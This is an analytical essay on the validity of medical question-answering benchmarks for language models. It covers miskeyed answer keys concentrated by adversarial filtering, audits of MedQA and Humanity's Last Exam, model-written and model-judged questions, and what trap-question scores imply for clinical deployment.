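Authors can build a hard benchmark by writing more questions than they need, testing them on a strong model and keeping the ones it fails. Suppose a team writes 1,000 candidates and 5% are miskeyed, meaning the answer key is wrong. The model matches the key on 90% of the sound questions but only 5% of the miskeyed ones, since it usually picks the best option.

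| | Candidates | Model matches the key | Model "fails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 950 | 855 | 95 |
| Miskeyed questions | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 857.5 | 142.5 |

A third of the failed questions are miskeyed (47.5 of 142.5), although only one candidate in twenty was. In general, if *e* is the share of miskeyed candidates, *s* the model's rate of matching the key on sound questions and *m* its rate on miskeyed ones, the miskeyed share of the failed questions is

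*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)]

Using a better model makes the problem worse. If the model answers 98% of the sound questions correctly, it fails only 19 of them, and 71% of all the questions it fails are miskeyed. If it answers only half of the sound questions correctly, 9% are. The filter therefore does the most damage when models have nearly mastered the material, which is also when authors are most tempted to use it. In the original example, a test-taker who always found the best answer would score 67% on the filtered set, and readers would probably assume the missing third was material that models still had to learn.

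Neither mARC-QA paper reports dropping questions that models answered correctly. Kim and colleagues wrote the 100 questions themselves and three physicians voted on them, so the share of wrong keys may be no higher than in other questions by the same writers. It is harder to rule out informal filtering, in which a writer tries drafts on a chatbot and drops the ones it answers correctly. The vote also gives limited assurance that the keys are right, since a real check would have had the physicians answer each question without seeing the key.

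### What audits of other benchmarks found

MedQA shows the same concentration in practice. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 the 1,273 test questions, and it missed 63. They then looked up those 63 on the exam-preparation sites that MedQA's questions came from. Fourteen had lost a figure needed to answer them. Another 12 were ambiguous in MedQA, and the sites had since corrected them. Together, these 26 questions make up 2% of the test but 41% of o1's apparent errors.

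One of the ambiguous questions describes a three-month-old baby with a heart murmur who has trouble breathing while feeding. The options include a missing piece of chromosome 22 and the mother's drinking during pregnancy. The site later added that the baby's muscles go into spasm when someone takes her blood pressure, a sign of low calcium that points to the missing piece of chromosome. The MedQA version still lacks this deciding detail, so a model that chooses alcohol is marked wrong without having been given it.

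The 2% is a minimum, since Liu and colleagues checked only the questions that o1 missed. This also makes the score hard to correct. Dropping the 26 questions would raise o1's score from 95% to 97%, but any flawed questions on which o1 matched the answer key would still count in its favour. A fair correction requires auditing the matched questions too, or at least a random sample of them.

The best-known dispute over answer keys concerns a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, a filter like the one in the example. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the company FutureHouse judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers incorrect or misleading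 in light of published research. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

The organisers' own check then put the figure at 18%, or 25% when they counted expert disagreement more strictly. Even the lowest of these figures is high for an answer key. Soon after the exam's release, Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind it, had offered rewards for reports of major errors, but many disputed answers evidently remained.

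A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole exam. Experts checked each question and its answer, using several models' attempts as extra evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions concerned only the written explanation or the formatting, so not all 1,143 had wrong answers. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had an invalid answer, while over 92% had sound question text. When the experts corrected an answer in this field, it was nearly always because the original was incorrect.

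One of their medical examples resembles a trap question with a wrong answer key. The patient has a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye and narrows the pupil. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells that runs through the brainstem. The correct answer is the midbrain, where the nerve begins, as any neurology textbook would suggest. Scored against the original key, a model that gave the textbook answer would have looked inflexible.

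Corrections like this raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 14% to 52% on the questions whose text or answer the experts revised, and the other models gained at least 30 points. GPT-5.2 also moved from third place to first on those questions, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the gain may be circular, because models helped find the errors and propose the repairs. Zhai and colleagues reduced this risk, but did not remove it, by leaving the final decision to experts and not accepting agreement among models as proof.

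### Would a wrong key make the answers indecisive?

Kim and colleagues defend their answer keys without an outside audit. They took the questions that most physicians missed and sorted them by how consistently each model answered over 15 runs. They argue that ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions should make both people and models indecisive, meaning that a model matches the key in some runs and misses it in others. DeepSeek-R1 was indecisive on only 15% of the questions most physicians missed, so they conclude that the benchmark has no systematic flaws.

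The argument fails when the answer key is wrong. Suppose a question's key is B, the best answer is C, and a model picks C in 14 of 15 runs. The model matches the key at most once, so Kim and colleagues would count it as "confidently incorrect". They would read this as a sign of real difficulty, even though the model almost always picked the best answer.

Kim and colleagues' prediction fits ambiguous questions better. If two options are equally defensible and a model chooses between them at random in each run, it has an 88% chance of matching the key in 5 to 10 of 15 runs, which counts as indecisive. But they used temperature zero where they could, so an ambiguous question can also produce a decisive result.

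The audit of Humanity's Last Exam provides some evidence on both points. Before the corrections, models stated high confidence in answers that the key counted as wrong. After experts fixed the questions and answers, calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy) on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 for GPT-5.2 and from 83 to 47 for Grok 4.1. Faults in the question text did lower confidence, as Kim and colleagues would expect, but repairing the text raised the models' average confidence by only 2 to 11 points out of 100. The comparison with Kim and colleagues is indirect because these models reported their own confidence, whereas Kim and colleagues measured agreement between runs.

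The physicians' answers support the mARC-QA keys better than the models' consistency does. If a key is plainly wrong and each physician has an 80% chance of rejecting it, at least four of the five will reject it about 74% of the time. Only three of the 100 questions had that many physicians against the key, and chance alone could easily explain those three, so probably very few keys are plainly wrong. The physicians' votes are less likely to expose a debatable key. If each physician has a 50% chance of rejecting it, at least four will do so only 19% of the time. Debatable keys are the more likely weakness in mARC-QA, since many of its keys depend on a judgement about what to do first.

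Kim and colleagues also inspected the eight questions that both DeepSeek-R1 and most of the physicians clearly missed, and found no systematic flaws. Those were the right questions to inspect, but the question writers were checking their own work. Shidara and colleagues report no such inspection for the later models, though Claude Opus 4.1 was confidently wrong on five questions, a quarter of those that most physicians missed. Physicians from outside the team could review those five in an afternoon.

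### When one model chooses the questions

Adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that a model fails, biases comparisons between models even when the answer key is perfect. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of the candidate questions correctly and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark and B still scores 80%, though neither is better than the other.

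*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with 18 language models and four existing test sets. The filtering method, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, using random portions of the training data. It removes the test questions that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats this until few easy ones are left. The researchers ran AFLite once for each model and tested all 18 models on every filtered set.

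Tests were harder when stronger models filtered the questions. Most models scored 80–90% on one set about whether one sentence follows from another. After the best model had filtered that set, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. The ranking of the models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had filtered itself, and none rose.

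People who write questions to fool a particular model create a similar bias. Phang and colleagues studied a dataset built by asking writers for examples that a model called RoBERTa-large would get wrong. On the last two rounds, most models scored near chance, and RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. These models are tiny by current standards, but the bias comes from how the questions were selected and should affect larger models too.

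The filter also tended to keep examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labelled each example in two of the sets, and the stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers agreed on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether those examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Whatever the reason, the comparison between models then depends on the most disputed labels.

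Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to the incentives as well. A developer can reach the top of a filtered benchmark with a model that makes fewer mistakes than the filter, or with one that makes as many mistakes on different questions. The filter also removes whatever the filtering model already does well, so the benchmark no longer covers the whole skill. (Samuel Bowman is also an author of the study by Phang and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent.)

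Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models, so that no single one is put at a disadvantage, but warn that this would not stop the filter from favouring disputed examples. It could also leave a larger share of miskeyed questions than filtering with one model. Suppose the question writers in the first example keep only the questions that two such models both fail, and the models' errors on each kind of question are unrelated. Then 9.5 sound questions and about 45 miskeyed ones survive, and the miskeyed share rises from 33% to 83%. Real models share many errors, which would make the rise smaller, but requiring every model to fail would still increase the miskeyed share.

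The other remedies are more promising. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the filter's own score to show how hard the benchmark is. Bowman and Dahl want several people to validate each example, so that benchmark developers can discard the ambiguous ones or accept every answer that trustworthy people support. They also point out that a question can still be usable when its key is debatable, as long as all the other options are clearly wrong. People who write trap questions could therefore put more of their effort into making sure that nobody can defend the lure.

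Writers of these questions can also select on the control case, which is the question with the blocker removed. They want lures that attract models, so they can keep a question if a model gives the familiar answer to its control case. This selection doesn't depend on whether the model agrees with the trap version's key, so a miskeyed trap should have little advantage over a sound one.

### Six models that write, judge and answer

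Writing questions by hand is slow, and both mARC-QA papers mention machine-generated questions as a way to expand the set. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) have since tried having models write ordinary exam questions. They presented the result, MedEvalArena, in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* in November 2026. Five of the eight authors had also worked on mARC-QA.

The study used six leading models from late 2025 in three roles. Each model wrote extremely difficult questions in the style of medical specialist exams, with five options, one best answer and an explanation. The researchers spread the topics across specialties in proportion to the number of US doctors in each.

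All six models then judged every question, including their own, while seeing the answer key and explanation. Each judge decided whether the question was logically valid, with a single defensible answer, and rated its medical accuracy from 1 (dangerous or false) to 5 (fully accurate and realistic). A question passed if at least four of the six judges called it valid and at least four rated its accuracy 3 or higher. Each model kept writing until 50 of its questions had passed. Finally, all six models answered the resulting 300 questions.

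| Model | Own questions that passed | Pass rate (%) | Accuracy on all 300 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55 of 58 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 of 65 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 of 66 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 67 of 105 | 63.8 | 85.7 |
| Grok 4 | 51 of 91 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57 of 124 | 46.0 | 88.3 |

The models differed far more in writing questions than in answering them. Their differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, though the study could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. DeepSeek V3.2 answered as well as GPT-5.1, but the judges rejected more than half of the questions DeepSeek wrote. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing a valid question may reveal more about medical reasoning than answering one, because the writer has to rule out every answer but one.

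That interpretation needs some caution because a writer can also raise its pass rate by writing easier questions, so pass rates should be read alongside difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the highest pass rates and wrote the easiest questions, which the six models answered with 96% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the hardest, which they answered with 84% accuracy, and 83% of its questions passed.

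The judges' ratings were closely linked to difficulty. Prem and colleagues found that average accuracy was 98.3% on the 79 questions that all six judges had rated 5, and 91.2% on the 232 questions that a majority had rated 5. Four of the judges were also more likely to give a question the top rating if they had answered it correctly, by 33 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, 29 for Gemini 3 Pro, 21 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 17 for GPT-5.1. Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 showed no clear link.

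The judges may have spotted real faults in the questions they rated lower, and those faults may also have led them to the "wrong" answers. Or they may have marked down sound questions because the key differed from the answer they would have given. Both probably happened, but the ratings alone can't show how often each did.

Judges might also favour their own work. Prem and colleagues estimated an advantage of 0 to 11 points, depending on the model, but none was statistically significant after they corrected for testing six models.

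As a partial check, five physicians answered a sample of 90 accepted questions and flagged 17 as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another physician, with access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for searching medical literature, reviewed the 17 and judged the answer key correct each time. If this process caught every wrong key in the sample, the share of wrong keys among all accepted questions is unlikely to exceed about 3%. But the final decisions were made by one person with access to an AI tool, which may make the same mistakes as the models.

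On the same sample, the physicians scored 86% and the models 94%, though the scoring favoured each side in some ways. The models were counted as correct on a question if at least three of the six were right. The physicians scored 92% on the 60 questions where two of them answered and a third settled any disagreement, and 73% on the other 30, where a single physician's answer counted.

The six models wrote 509 candidate questions, and the panel of judges rejected 164 of them. No physician systematically reviewed the rejected questions, so nobody knows how many were sound.

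### Screening trap questions by vote

For trap questions, the rejected pile may hold the best material. The key contradicts the familiar answer by design, so a judge who falls for the lure will think that the question is miskeyed and vote against it. Suppose that each of six judges has the same chance of doing so, independently of the others, and approves the question otherwise:

| Chance that a judge falls for the lure | Passes if four of six must approve | Passes if all six must approve |
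|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 26% |
| 50% | 34% | 1.6% |
| 80% | 1.7% | less than 0.01% |

Keeping only the questions where most models agree with the answer key removes almost every sound question that would fool most models. Requiring all the models to agree removes even fairly mild traps. The finished set would then make it look as if models had overcome the problem. Keeping only the questions that models get wrong has the opposite fault, because it keeps questions with wrong answer keys along with those that fool models.

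The loss should be smaller than these figures imply, because judges see the key and the explanation. It is easier to recognise that a man without a spleen can't bleed from it than to notice this unprompted. The MedEvalArena panel did accept many questions that its own members later got wrong, but those were ordinary exam questions. No one had asked the writers for lures or blockers, so the results don't show whether models can write good trap questions or judge them fairly. *MedEinst* did use a vote of three models to approve its trap cases, but two of those models also took the test.

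Voting can also let flawed questions through. If a writer overlooks the detail that rules out the familiar answer and marks that answer as correct, judges who tend to make the same mistake will approve it, and a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong.

Model votes are more useful for deciding which questions physicians should review first. Zhai and colleagues used roughly this approach. Experts could re-examine a question when several strong models failed it, but agreement among the models did not settle the answer. For a trap question, the model judges could also answer narrower questions, such as whether the stem establishes that the spleen is gone and whether any other listed organ lies near the broken ribs. A judge that would fall for the lure may still answer each of these correctly. Physicians could then answer the original question without seeing the key. They could also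 review a random sample of the rejected questions to estimate how many sound traps the vote had removed.

### Can new private questions replace the old ones?

The mARC-QA questions have been public since February 2025, and having models write a new set on demand seems an easy way to deal with leaked test questions. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since running any one of the six main models or four cheaper ones through all 300 MedEvalArena questions cost between $0.19 and $9.27. Prem and colleagues also compared their questions with more than 200,000 public exam questions and other medical texts, and found no exact or near-exact copies.

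A search for matching wording can't establish that a question requires a new line of reasoning. A model that has read the mARC-QA case about the missing brain could write one about a missing kidney in different words, and another model could solve it by the same remembered trick. Generating questions from templates would yield hundreds of variants on amputated limbs and blood pressure cuffs, but mARC-QA already has many variants and too few distinct ideas.

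Scores on new questions also can't be compared directly with old scores, because a lower score may only mean that the new set is harder, as may be the case with Mercor's private medical image questions. Testing an older model on both sets would help, but with sets as small as mARC-QA the comparison would be very rough. The difference between a model's scores on two separate sets of 100 questions has a standard error of about 6 points when accuracy is near 75%, so a drop of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Prem and colleagues estimate that detecting a 3-point difference between models would take about 2,900 questions. Detecting the same difference between models and physicians would take 4,500 physician responses, or 900 from each of five physicians. Models can write that many questions, but the physicians' time would be expensive.

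Keeping a benchmark private also prevents outsiders from auditing its answer key. Liu and colleagues traced MedQA's faults by comparing public questions with their public sources, and FutureHouse could dispute the answers in Humanity's Last Exam because it could read them. A private benchmark with a third of its keys wrong could produce low scores for years without anyone noticing the errors. One compromise is to score models on a private set, have physicians from outside the team check its keys, and publish the whole set when a new one replaces it. The published sets would also need version numbers and a way to pass on corrections, which MedQA lacked when the exam sites fixed their questions.

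## What do the scores say about clinical use?

Even if the questions were private and the answer keys were correct, a hospital would still be unsure what a score of 50% or 75% means for its patients. Kim and colleagues concede that their questions are unrealistic, and that they may seem punitive because they target rules of thumb that usually help. They defend the questions as stress tests of a skill that doctors need. A doctor or model that can't drop a rule when it doesn't fit the patient may do harm. The team does not claim that the scores predict how well a doctor or model would perform in a clinic.

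Default rules are usually right, but every mARC-QA question is meant to be an exception to one. The test therefore rewards a model for overriding rules and cannot penalise it for doing so too often.

### When following the rule causes fewer mistakes

Suppose a familiar rule gives the right answer except when a case contains a blocker, which happens in one case in 1,000. Over 100,000 cases, a model that always follows the rule makes 100 mistakes. A second model catches every blocker but also overrides the rule in 1% of ordinary cases, so it makes 999 mistakes. On a test containing only cases with blockers, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%.

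More generally, let *b* be the share of cases with a blocker, *m* the share of blockers that the second model misses, and *f* the share of ordinary cases in which it needlessly overrides the rule. It makes fewer mistakes than the rule-follower when

*f*(1 − *b*) < *b*(1 − *m*)

If blockers occur once in 1,000 cases and the model catches them all, flexibility helps more than it hurts only when *f* is below about 0.1%. If *f* is 1%, blockers have to occur in at least about 1% of cases.

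Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. Let *h* be the harm of a missed blocker divided by the harm of a needless override. The second model then does less harm in total when

*h* > *f*(1 − *b*) / [*b*(1 − *m*)]

With the original numbers, the ranking reverses when a missed blocker is about ten times as harmful as a needless override:

| Harm of a missed blocker (needless override = 1) | Total harm in 100,000 cases, always following the rule | Total harm in 100,000 cases, catching every blocker |
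|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 999 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 999 |

If the second model catches only three blockers in four, the turning point rises from 10 to about 13.

The value of *h* depends on what the model does when it overrides the rule. If it only asks one more question, *h* could easily be in the thousands, because a needless override takes a minute and a missed blocker may lead to a death. If it cancels a head scan, *h* would be far below 1, because a needless override could kill someone with a brain bleed, while a missed blocker would only lead to an unnecessary scan of a man without a brain. By this measure, the best-known mARC-QA question is a poor argument for flexibility, though the ability it tests may matter more elsewhere.

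Kim and colleagues could make two good replies. First, unusual cases are individually rare but may be common in total. A thousand different blockers, each present in one patient in 100,000, would together affect about 1% of patients, which is roughly the rate at which the second model breaks even. Second, the frequency of blockers can change suddenly. Kim and colleagues mention outbreaks of new diseases such as COVID-19, when a rule that had worked for years could fail for many patients in the same month. A model used at hundreds of hospitals would then repeat the mistake in all of them.

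### Do models abandon sound judgements too easily?

The 1% rate of needless overrides is invented, so the objection needs evidence that models do override needlessly. Some evidence comes from script concordance tests, which medical educators use to assess reasoning under uncertainty. Each question gives a short case, a working hypothesis and a new finding. The test-taker decides how much the finding raises or lowers the likelihood of the hypothesis, usually on a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 means no change. The score reflects agreement with a panel of experts (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, *Script Concordance Tests*, 2008). In the usual scheme, if nine experts choose 0 and three choose −1, an answer of 0 earns a full point and −1 earns a third of a point.

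Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave 750 such questions to language models. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. NEJM AI published an expanded version with ten models in 2025. According to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of that version, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5%. The reasoning models did at least as well as students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

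About 30% of the questions presented a finding that should not change the hypothesis. The models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time, according to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, which draws on an interview with McCoy. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* quotes the paper as saying that reasoning-tuned models "Underused the 0 response".

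That is a poor result, but 90% is not an estimate of *f*. A test-taker who chose among the five answers at random would pick something other than 0 in 80% of cases. An answer of +1 also counts as treating the finding as significant, although such a small shift from 0 would rarely change what a doctor does next.

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment as patient evidence evolves* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a study with real patient records, found almost the reverse. Models estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then estimated it again after receiving new evidence. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, neutral evidence left the estimate unchanged, and redundant evidence moved it by an average of 0.74 percentage points. Strong signs of worsening raised it by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered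 it by only 26. The model did ignore uninformative evidence, but that is of little use when it was barely better than chance at telling which patients would need a ventilator (0.545 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The format may explain much of the difference, since a script concordance question encourages a reaction to the new finding, while a numerical risk estimate can remain unchanged. Other results fall in between. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compares two versions of a case, one with repeated evidence added and one with irrelevant text added. Neither addition should affect the diagnosis, but the models' next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and setting. Some of that may be ordinary variation between runs.

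Questioning an answer can also make a model change it. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, four chatbots answered 376 ordinary exam questions and were then asked "Are you sure?" They changed 4% to 8% of their answers, with almost no effect on accuracy. Grok changed 30 answers and ended up with two fewer correct.

GPT-5.1 showed the opposite fault in a test of default rules outside medicine. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models rules about invented objects, then added facts one at a time. An everyday equivalent is the rule that heavy blocks are normally on the table, followed by the fact that one heavy block is an exception. When GPT-5.1 had accepted a conclusion, it answered correctly 97% of the time if a new fact supported that conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time if the new fact defeated it.

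The 3.5% score probably overstates GPT-5.1's inflexibility. A model had to change its answer from "yes" to "no" to get credit, but an exception to the rule arguably leaves the block's location unknown. In conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 ended with its original answer only 43% of the time, so it may often have switched to "unknown". Even so, its performance is much closer to the inflexibility that Kim and colleagues describe than to overcorrection.

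DERELAB also measures how often an irrelevant fact makes a model switch to a wrong answer. This happened in up to 36% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but in less than 6% for every other model. GPT-5.1's rate was about 1%.

The results for Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without extended reasoning, suggest that a model can become more flexible without becoming erratic. Turning on reasoning raised its accuracy on defeating facts from 31% to 87%. It also cut the rate of wrong changes after irrelevant facts from 1.4% to 0.2% on the easier problems, but raised it from 1.3% to 2.6% on the harder ones. In the medical example with one blocker per 1,000 cases, that 1.3-point increase would add about 13 needless overrides for every blocker the model had a chance to catch.

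### Staged cases and real patients

Trap questions present all the facts at once, whereas a doctor usually starts with a few and collects more. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases that unfold in stages. The models had to list the possible diagnoses (the differential diagnosis), choose tests, settle on a final diagnosis and plan treatment. Each question could have several correct answers, and a model passed only if it gave all of them and no wrong ones.

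The models did best on the final diagnosis, but their failure rates for the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while clinicians keep several possibilities open. This finding sounds much like the Einstellung effect, and it concerns situations that doctors face every day.

The study supports a narrower conclusion, that the models are probably weaker at differential diagnosis than at final diagnosis. All-or-nothing scoring makes long lists very hard. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right only 20% of the time. But differential diagnosis also scored lowest on a more forgiving measure, about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis. No physicians took the test, however, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. The cases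 also contained no deliberate lures. If a model had fixed on a wrong idea at the first stage, it should have carried that idea through to the final diagnosis. The models did best at that stage, though by then they had much more information.

According to the medical reference service epocrates, an April 2026 study in *Science* found that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks. On real emergency department cases, o1 was correct 67.1% of the time and the physicians 50.0% to 55.3%. Yet o1 had trailed physicians by 18 points on the trap questions in mARC-QA. This is only one model, and the two studies used different physicians, but the contrast is a strong reason not to use mARC-QA to rank models and doctors by clinical ability.

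None of these studies, including both mARC-QA papers, measures the same models on both trap questions and patient care. Researchers could start by using old hospital records to test whether a model's trap scores predict its mistakes better than its ordinary exam scores do. Even if they did, that would not show that patients benefit. Adam Rodman, who co-wrote the *Science* study, told JMIR that the diagnostic results hold with real clinical data but that deploying a model may still make no difference to care. McCoy is planning clinical trials to find out whether deployment makes a difference.

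### What a hospital would need to see

A trap score could still inform a decision about deployment if researchers reported it alongside the same model's results on ordinary cases. The controls are the obvious choice, and some of them should include an odd detail that doesn't change the answer. If surgeons had removed the injured cyclist's appendix instead of his spleen, for example, the spleen would still be the most likely source of bleeding, and a model that overrides the rule whenever the history is unusual would get this wrong.

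The report should also separate wrong answers from deferrals, in which the model passes the case to a clinician. Kim and colleagues suggest deferral for unusual cases. A needless override then does much less harm, because it takes up a clinician's time instead of leading to a wrong treatment. But the model has to notice that a case is unusual before it can defer, which is what trap questions test. *ROUNDS* (2026), a study of misleading advice, reports that when models gave up a correct diagnosis, they replaced it with a wrong one more often than they abstained. Deferral rates on trap questions alone would not be enough, since a model that is generally biased towards asking for help would look excellent.

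The following table shows what such a report might contain for two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Trap cases: correct / deferred / wrong | 50% / 5% / 45% | 90% / 8% / 2% |
| Ordinary cases: correct / deferred / wrong | 98.9% / 1% / 0.1% | 94.5% / 5% / 0.5% |
| Wrong answers in 100,000 cases, if 1 in 1,000 has a blocker | 145 | 502 |
| Wrong answers in 100,000 cases, if 1 in 100 has a blocker | 549 | 515 |
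| Deferrals in 100,000 cases, if 1 in 1,000 has a blocker | 1,004 | 5,003 |

The trap scores alone favour model B, but when one case in 1,000 has a blocker, it gives more than three times as many wrong answers as model A and sends clinicians five times as many cases. When one case in 100 has a blocker, model B gives slightly fewer wrong answers than model A. A hospital that knew how common blockers were among its patients could use the matching row and weight the mistakes by harm. This weighting would favour model B if missed blockers were especially dangerous at that hospital.

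*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models check medical physics calculations, makes a similar projection. It reports what share of a model's alarms would be real if 1% of the calculations were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged about 11% of correct results as wrong. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in ten would point to a real error, even if the model caught every one.

The hardest requirement to meet in such a report is the number of ordinary cases. If a model makes no needless overrides in *n* independent cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 3% after a hundred cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, as the first example requires, would take about 3,000 ordinary cases with no needless overrides. Writing these cases should be much easier than writing traps, because hospital records and existing exams contain many cases where the usual rule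 applies.
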